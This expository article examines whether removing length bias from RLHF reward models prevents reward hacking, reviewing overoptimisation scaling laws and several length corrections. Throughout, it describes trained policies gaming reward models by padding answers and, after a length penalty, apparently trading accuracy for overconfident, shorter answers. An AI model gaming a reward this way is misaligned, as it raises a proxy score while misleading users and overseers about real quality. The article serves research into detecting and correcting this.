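# Whether removing one known bias, such as length, from a reward model is enough to stop reward hacking

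## How reward models learn shortcuts and how training exploits them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers and use it in place of the humans, because collecting human judgements of every answer a language model produces in training would cost too much. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most leading chat models were trained with some variant of it.

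The score is a proxy for true quality, which is whatever the reward model is supposed to measure. Experimenters have to estimate true quality too, usually by factual accuracy or an independent judge. Where score and quality differ, training optimises the score. The best-known example is length. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, and policies trained on those scores write longer answers. The obvious remedy is a single-feature correction, which is any change to the data, training, score or objective meant to stop one named feature from earning reward. Whether this ends the exploitation depends on how the bias enters the reward model and what optimisation does with the remaining biases.

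### Fitting a score to comparisons

An annotator sees a prompt x with two answers, A and B, and picks one. The usual statistical model for that choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a hidden score r and lets only the difference count:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the choices in the data look as probable as possible. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it out, the loss to minimise is the average over all pairs of

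−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this loss as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss leaves the zero level of the score arbitrary for each prompt. It also has no term for why the annotator preferred an answer, so the reward model can lower it by using any property that differs between preferred and rejected answers.

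Three invented pairs are enough to show how a reward model can learn a positive weight on length. Suppose the model uses only two features, length in hundreds of words and correctness (1 or 0), and computes r = a × length + c × correctness.

| Pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference in length | Difference in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 words, correct | 100 words, wrong | +2 | +1 |
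| B | 250 words, correct | 150 words, correct | +1 | 0 |
| C | 100 words, correct | 200 words, wrong | −1 | +1 |

With both weights at zero, the model gives every pair a probability of one half, and the first training step moves each weight in proportion to half the sum of its column, which is ½(2 + 1 − 1) = 1 for length and ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1 for correctness. A step size of 0.5 sets both weights to 0.5, so an extra 100 words now adds as much to the score as being correct, even though the better answer in pair C was the shorter one. A wrong answer of 300 words scores 1.5 and a correct one of 100 words scores 1.0. Further training helps, but the weight on length cannot return to zero because only length separates the two answers in pair B. After very many steps, correctness has about twice the weight of length, and a wrong answer still scores higher than the right one if it is more than 200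 words longer.

Real preference data often favor longer answers. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) audits Human-155k, a pool of human comparisons, and finds that the shorter answer was preferred in only 40.3% of pairs. This is in line with older datasets, where *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% to 63.1% of the labels. The difference can also be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Filtering can even reverse the pattern. When the Human-155k audit kept only the tenth of the pairs rated most valuable by TracIn, a method for estimating each example's influence on training, the shorter answer was preferred in 80.6% of them. These counts don't establish that annotators chose answers because of their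 length, as the audit itself cautions, but a reward model fitted to the pairs will pick up the association either way.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts other than length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### Why length is a hard case

A spurious feature is a property that affects the reward model's score but, with everything else equal, does not make the answer better, such as an apology that adds nothing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines the term precisely for a given list of measurable features and a given collection of answers. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features on the list are held constant. A feature may therefore be spurious for one list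 or collection and not for another.

Length fits this definition badly, because the annotator in pair B may well have chosen the longer answer for a useful example it contained. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of useful content. They treated the quality a judge perceives as the sum of "desirability" (correctness, consistency, absence of toxicity), which does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does, and which they measured by conditional entropy. GPT-4 wrote answers under various instructions and judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% means an even match. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost to the ordinary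 answers. Answers written in response to a request for detail beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

The judge seems to have rewarded information, which longer answers usually contain more of. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judge was a language model and an answer pasted three times is annoying for reasons unrelated to how much information it contains. But if this separation of information from length is even roughly right, a correction that removes all the reward associated with length overcorrects, because it also removes reward for adding useful information. In clinical comparisons, the preference for longer answers does look like bias. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that the preferred answers are systematically longer, often without higher quality on the criteria that matter for patient safety.

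### How optimisation puts the score to work

In the simplest method, best-of-N selection, the developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without training any model. In the invented example, if sixteen sampled answers are all correct, the longest is always kept.

Researchers measure how strongly best-of-N optimises by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy, which is the language model before optimisation. The divergence is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they separate. For best-of-N, they take it to be log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

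Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard objective pays for reward and charges for distance:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ the reference policy, y an answer drawn from π, and β sets the price of moving away. Training algorithms only approximate the solution, but the solution has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

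The term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by an exponential of its score. If one of two correct answers is 200 words longer, the weights from the first training step above give it a score one point higher. The optimum then multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 7 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, even a modest weight on a spurious feature can make the policy almost certain to favor answers with that feature.

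In the formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. As Lamparth and colleagues stress, two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore still produce different policies. So ranking accuracy on a fixed test set of answers, collected in advance, doesn't determine what training against the reward model will do.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the closed form above for the reward:

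r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituted into the Bradley–Terry probability, the Z(x) terms cancel, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

−log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

The reward is now implicit in how much the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. The comparisons are the same and still favour longer answers. Because there is no separate score to edit, a correction must change the data or the objective.

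### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising true quality, or while lowering it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward, and prove that almost no proxy qualifies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) summarises this definition as requiring the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling. By that standard, correcting one feature could be enough only if it happened to leave a perfect reward, which makes the answer trivial. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and they say hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy had achieved.

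The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels, and the experimenters optimised policies against these smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score under optimisation went on rising. This is reward overoptimisation. For best-of-N, with d the square root of the KL distance, the gold score followed

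R = d(α − γd)

where α captures the early gain and γ the growing loss. Quality peaks at d = α/(2γ) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Having fitted the curve on N up to 1,000, they used it to predict results up to N = 60,000, and it held. For reinforcement learning the loss term grew with log d instead, and training covered far more KL distance for the same gain, so KL is a poor yardstick for comparing the two methods. The KL penalty worked like early stopping: it halted the policy sooner but bought no extra quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may be sensitive to training settings.

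For quality to fall, and not merely level off, the reward model's errors must favour particular behaviour. Random error would not cause a decline. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a constant error does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers outside the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training set, so the reward model extends the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds.

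Because the experiment defines quality by the gold model's scores, it cannot detect differences between what annotators choose and what people really want. If annotators prefer long answers even when the extra length doesn't help, a gold model fitted to their choices will give longer answers higher scores, and the experiment will count the added length as an improvement.

Later work has found the same pattern with newer models. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical training run with rubric-based rewards peaked at 31.2% on an outside test around step 240, then got worse while its training score climbed to 72%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with 70 billion parameters and best-of-N up to 8,192, and tested how much additional comparison data helps. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square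 root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% when the data grow from 600 pairs to 300,000. More data of the same sort therefore helps only slowly, at least when a model supplies the preferences.

The rise and fall does not have to occur with every reward model, because the pattern depends on the model's errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that it is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods such as best-of-N, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other patterns that theory allows, including steady improvement and immediate decline.

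Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference model. When the penalty for moving away was loose, win rates often peaked after only a quarter of the data. Adding a length correction to the objective of a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

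### Three meanings of "enough"

That experiment shows why "enough" needs a definition. Someone who calls a length correction sufficient may mean only that length no longer earns reward. This claim is the easiest to check, and it is the correction's direct aim. Even so, the result depends on which answers are tested, since a reward model can show no length bias on a fixed test set and still reward length in the answers an optimised policy produces.

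Correcting a reward model for one feature does nothing to stop other spurious features from earning reward. The common correction for length estimates its linear contribution to the score and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, on the answers used for the estimate, this leaves the measured weight on every other listed feature unchanged. Any spurious feature that still earns reward afterwards is called a residual bias. If the correction also changes how much the optimised policy shows one of these features, without improving true quality, the result is called bias substitution.

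Developers mostly want to know whether true quality stops falling as optimisation continues. It can stop falling even if the reward model still has biases, provided that N is small or the KL penalty is strong enough to halt training before those biases do damage. Quality can keep falling even when the reward model gives zero weight to every feature anyone thought to list, because it may misjudge unfamiliar answers in ways that nobody has identified. Overcorrection can also lower quality, so a fall after a correction does not by itself show that training is exploiting another feature.

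## Length corrections and what they left unmeasured

From 2020, papers on summarisation and web question answering reported that language models wrote longer answers after RLHF. Most researchers dismissed this as a by-product of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, according to Singhal and colleagues, whose own experiments in 2023 traced it mainly to the reward models.

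Length was also easy to study because it can be measured by counting tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), while detecting flattery or unjustified confidence requires a judge. The corrections of the next three years therefore had a clear target and an obvious measure of success. Most of them reduced length bias, but researchers seldom checked for other biases.

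### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies written by a language model, which was instructed to be unhelpful, or something similar, for one reply in each pair.

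"A Long Way to Go" separates the effect of length from other gains by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each bin. The weighted average of these differences is the gain that a shift to longer answers does not explain. The paper also runs PPO without a learned reward model, using the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT) and ignores what the answer says. For further comparison, it samples eight answers from the reference policy and keeps the longest.

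| Setting | Answer length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The win rates are against the reference policy, on 500 prompts per setting, with OpenAI models simulating the annotators. The 2.0% for WebGPT is probably too low, because answers from before and after training differ so much in length that few bins contain both. Tripling the KL penalty kept answers closer to their original length, and the share rose to 15.1%. The figure for Stack is high because its answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

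In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a reward for length alone did about as well as a reward model trained on human judgements. They warn that their metric, which uses simulated annotators, may have a length bias, but a preference for longer answers can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the length-only run averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, the length-only run produced longer answers (167 tokens) that won less often (53%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. If so, the reward for length also changed other properties of the answers, and removing that reward would probably change them too.

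### The first countermeasures

Four of their countermeasures changed PPO but not the reward model: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, subtracting a length penalty, and replacing overlong answers in each training batch with others. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and replacing long answers worked only on WebGPT; in the other settings the reward stopped improving. Where training worked, answers were nearly always shorter than under ordinary PPO, but they were always longer than the reference policy's and never won more than half of the comparisons with ordinary PPO. The share of the gain due to length hardly changed.

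Changing the preference data had larger and less predictable effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and the trained policy wrote shorter answers than the reference policy. Those answers beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although the data no longer favoured length.

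They looked for the reason in how the reward models trained. On most pairs, the models gave the two answers similar scores. In most of the pairs they separated confidently, annotators had preferred the longer answer. Most of the models' confident mistakes involved scoring the longer answer higher when annotators had chosen the shorter one. Length seems to have been the only feature that was easy to learn from this data.

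A second change to the data, random pairing, added comparisons between an answer to the prompt and an answer to an unrelated prompt. It did not reduce accuracy in any setting. On RLCD it also cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.43 on a fixed set of answers. But the policy trained on the new scores wrote longer answers than before, with length rising from 94 to 112 tokens.

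### Splitting the score and discarding half

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a second with 560 million. The smaller model had a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, which blurs the meaning of an answer but leaves its length intact. During training, they multiplied the two outputs, an arrangement known as a product of experts, and applied the usual comparison loss to the product. Once the small model accounts for the comparisons that length can explain, the large model gains less by learning length itself. They then used only the large model for PPO.

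This loss has no term for length, so the small model could in principle absorb any feature crude enough to survive the noise. That makes the method less specific to a single feature than the later ones. However, Shen and colleagues measured only length, and much of the correlation remained. It fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. They acknowledge that the method may not remove the bias completely.

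With the correction, the Alpaca policy's answers were about 15% shorter than under ordinary PPO, and human annotators gave them a 57% win rate. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to another language model, improved slightly. Scores from five reward models were mixed. The LLaMA policy trained with the correction scored lower than the ordinary one on all five, on both prompt sets. Its answers may have been worse, or only shorter.

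Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put both scores into one network and named length explicitly. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same internal features. One head produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The ranking term is the ordinary comparison loss applied to r_Q + r_L, so the two heads together have to explain the annotators' choices.
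2. The length term is |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. It is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no linear relation to length and the length score follows it perfectly.
3. The orthogonality term is |W_Q · W_L|, the absolute dot product of the two heads' weights. It pushes the heads to read different directions of the shared features.

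The weights are normalised because setting W_Q to zero would trivially satisfy the last two terms. The length head is discarded for reinforcement learning.

The quality head, trained on 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, had a correlation of −0.03 with length. Its Kendall rank correlation with length was 0.008, compared with 0.422 for an ordinary reward model, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

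The accuracy figures in the same paper suggest that some length bias remains despite these numbers. The quality head agreed with annotators on 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the head must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of them, more often than the annotators did but less often than the ordinary reward model (about 78%). This is probably because the length term computes the correlation over the preferred answers in a batch, and separately over the rejected ones, so it compares answers to different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that optimisation exploits.

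*ODIN* compares policies at similar average lengths so that the evaluation doesn't reward length. With GPT-4 as judge on 300 prompts, policies trained on the quality head beat those from ordinary reward models across nearly the whole range of lengths, even when the ordinary runs had extra tuning and length penalties. Eight students agreed with GPT-4 after rating answers to 60 prompts in each comparison. The quality-head policies scored about 34.6 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, up from 32.7 before training and compared with 33.9 for the ordinary reward model. Their scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed level. The paper leaves other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

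### A length term inside DPO

Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened answers in the same three settings, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO objective in 2024, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The idea is to charge the policy α for every token, so that it maximises r(x, y) − α|y| minus the usual KL penalty, where |y| is the length of the answer. Solving for the reward as in ordinary DPO gives

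r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

and the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] + α(|preferred| − |rejected|))

The last term changes how much each pair contributes. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and both logarithms are zero, so every pair in ordinary DPO has a weight of 0.5. If α = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term gives it a lead of one point, which lowers the starting weight to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

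The correction term affects only length, so any other shortcut in the comparisons still influences training. This may be why win rates still declined with such a correction in the overoptimisation study by Rafailov and colleagues, though win rates don't show what the policy was exploiting.

### Prompts that need long answers

All of these methods treat length the same way for every prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that some questions need a long explanation and others only a single fact. Treating both alike overcorrects on the questions that need a long explanation, and they argue that this is why length corrections so often reduce accuracy.

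Their correction keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, which reads only the prompt and outputs a weight p(x). The final score is r_Q(x, y) + p(x) × r_L(x, y), so the length score r_L still counts, but more for some prompts than for others. They trained it on WebGPT with a 7-billion-parameter model, alongside an ordinary reward model, one trained on length-balanced data, and their own version of ODIN.

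| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where the longer answer was preferred | Errors where the shorter answer was preferred | Policy's average answer length | Policy's wins and losses against the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 125 | 25% to 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 206 | 28% to 31% |
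| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | 228 | 37% to 28% |

The prompt-dependent model is the only correction here that improves on the ordinary reward model, both in accuracy and in the policy it trains. GPT-4o judged the answers without adjusting for length, which if anything should have favoured the ordinary policy, since its answers were longer.

The two columns of errors don't establish that the third head has learned which questions need detail, because they mostly reflect how often each model picks the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" when the annotators preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" when they preferred the shorter, regardless of what the question asked for. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would therefore make no errors on the first group and get every pair in the second wrong.

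A better test used questions from four forums, including ones on legal advice and baking. The experimenters lengthened and shortened answers and measured how much this changed each reward model's accuracy. Under their method, the effect varied roughly in line with the link between length and human ratings in each forum, while the effect under ODIN was lower. But four forums is a small sample, and the human ratings may contain the bias that the method is supposed to remove.

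The method removed less of the correlation with length on other data, leaving it at 0.32 on a set of assistant dialogues and 0.20 on Stack. The corrected reward model was more accurate than the ordinary one on the dialogues but not on Stack. It was also no more accurate on WebGPT when the training was repeated with Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. The results for the trained policies cover only answer lengths and win rates, so they don't show whether any other feature increased. The paper also mentions that in preliminary experiments length hacking did not appear with every model and dataset.

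### Fitting a curve to the bias

The relation between score and length can be nonlinear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire its length bias. They then train a small network of about 6,400 parameters to output, from an answer's length alone, a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage, they continue training the reward model on the comparisons, with an added penalty on the correlation between its score and the small network's output. Training in this stage alternates between the two models every eight steps, so that the fitted curve follows the bias as it changes.

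The curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or, in some cases, declined slightly. A linear penalty steep enough for short answers would therefore lower the scores of long ones too much, but in practice this made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line and kept the rest of the procedure, the length-controlled win rate, which removes the estimated effect of length on the judge's verdicts, dropped from 72.6% to 71.7%. An ordinary reward model reached 68.3%.

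They show the remaining relation between score and length only in plots, but their accuracy figures allow a rough check. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 65% of pairs and the corrected one in about 57%, close to the annotators' rate. With the Qwen2.5-7B model, overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% to 69.8%). An earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), reported a larger loss with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 70.7% to 68.0%.

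Of these corrections, this one has the broadest evidence that it improves policies. The length-controlled win rate rose with best-of-8 selection, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores several answers to a prompt against each other. The gain was largest with GRPO, where the win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% while answers became 22% shorter. The DPO policies also improved on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversation, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit.

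### Why a better win rate does not settle the question

The case for these methods is good. Length bias was large, the corrections reduced it, and in most of the comparisons the policies wrote shorter answers that judges liked at least as well. Human raters agreed in the two studies that included them. If the policies had switched entirely from exploiting length to exploiting some harmful feature, factual accuracy or instruction-following would probably have fallen, but the experiments that tested for a drop found none. These results put some limit on the damage from any such switch, at least for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under fairly mild optimisation.

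But the experimenters who tested the four corrections to reward models never counted another stylistic feature, such as lists, bold text or flattery, in the policy's answers before and after the correction. A win rate is a poor substitute because the judge may have the reward model's other biases. Suppose a corrected reward model no longer rewards length but still rewards bulleted lists, and the policy learns to write shorter answers full of bullets. If the judge also favors bullets, the reward's correlation with length is near zero, answers are shorter, and the win rate rises, so every measure in these papers would indicate success. Comparing answers of equal length, or adjusting the verdicts for length, removes only the judge's length bias.

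In a small 2023 experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, where short refusals often do well. Its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO did not make the answers longer. The outputs still "started to look strange eventually", which the researchers attributed to other shallow features, though they did not measure which ones.

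## Two length corrections tested under optimisation

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind and found none that measured how confident the optimised policy sounded. Confidence is worth checking after a length correction because hedges and caveats add length. Their experiments include two tests of length corrections. In the first, they trained policies with a length penalty and then measured confidence, accuracy and sycophancy. In the second, they applied a published calibration method to five reward models and checked whether length still influenced which answers won.

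### A length penalty during training

The first test used GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, in this case four. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. Adding the same number to all four rewards doesn't change these values, so only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect training.

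The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open model. Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward to

r(x, y) − λ × tokens / 100

and trained with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each setting. Each run took 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a large collection of instructions, and no answer could exceed 256 tokens during training.

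The highest setting, λ = 8, penalises length heavily. An answer that is 50 tokens shorter gains four points. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a four-point lead means a 98% chance that an annotator prefers the leading answer. The experimenters chose the λ values in advance rather than estimating them from the reward model's actual length bias.

After training, each policy answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and gave a probability that each answer was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers. MMLU tested knowledge with multiple-choice exam questions. To measure sycophancy, the experimenters had a user challenge the policy's first answer and counted how often the policy changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

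| Measure | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
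| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers grouped by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

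At λ = 8 the answers were shorter, as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not change. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were right. Sycophancy did not clearly change, but the untrained policy already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when challenged, so it had limited room to increase. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to expressed confidence while accuracy declined, which would make this a case of bias substitution.

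### Substitution, or damage from brevity

Two results support this reading. With λ = 0, confidence, calibration and accuracy stayed close to the untrained policy's levels, so the penalty caused the damage rather than RLHF in general, at least over 600 steps. Higher stated confidence alone can't explain the damage either, because accuracy doesn't depend on stated confidence and AUROC stays the same if the policy shifts its whole confidence scale upwards.

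A plausible mechanism is that dropping a hedge raises the reward in two ways under a length penalty, because the answer gets shorter and the reward model scores it higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including this one, on correct answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". The hedge reduced the models' accuracy in picking the correct answer by an average of 22.6%.

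But confidence did not rise in the runs with λ = 0, which used the same reward model. The penalty alone might account for the change, since at λ = 8 it subtracts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, however the reward model scores hedging. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers contributed, but they expect that a regression of its scores on stated confidence, comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for length, would confirm that it did. Neither explanation directly accounts for the stated probabilities, because "90%" takes no more space than "80%".

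Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from the drop in accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8, and only 4 of the 19 added points came from higher confidence. A policy that states about 80% confidence in every answer will look more overconfident whenever it gets fewer answers right.

Accuracy may have dropped simply because a strong penalty on length makes answers worse. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps because of the 256-token limit. The weaker penalty, λ = 4, cancelled that increase without clearly changing accuracy or confidence. The clear damage appeared at λ = 8, where answers were 11% shorter than the untrained policy's. That pattern fits overcorrection at least as well as substitution. Lamparth and colleagues treat λ = 4 as an intermediate case that four runs were too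 few to resolve, and the averages do move in the direction they expect.

The steady MMLU score does not rule out direct damage. The policy answers MMLU questions with a single letter, which a length penalty cannot shorten. The score therefore shows that the policy kept its knowledge, but not that it could still write out a correct answer.

The experimenters also did not check whether the penalised policies refused more questions. They consider this unlikely, but a refusal would count as a wrong answer and lower the accuracy. The table contains a small hint of something like this. If calibration error and accuracy cover the same answers, the error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. At λ = 8 the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43, a difference slightly too large for rounding. Some answers may have lacked a readable confidence and counted only towards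 accuracy, though a different way of computing the bins could also explain this.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions can account for only about three points in either direction, so most of that width must come from differences between the four runs. The penalty probably did far more harm in some runs than in others.

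Trivia is also a narrow measure of quality. The policies were trained on general instructions, and Lamparth and colleagues do not report whether their answers to such instructions got better or worse. They acknowledge that they tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and that a single judge graded all the TriviaQA results. The experiment is still good evidence that a policy can get much worse at answering questions in its own words while its answers get shorter and its multiple-choice accuracy holds steady. It is weaker evidence that the reward model's bias towards confidence caused the decline.

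### Caution after a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier result as a second example. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), Miao, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without a length penalty. The reward model was trained on comparisons of helpful and harmless assistant replies. Throughout training, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of its starting model. Without the penalty, the policies got much worse in the later stages. With it, training was more stable, but the win rate still declined towards the end.

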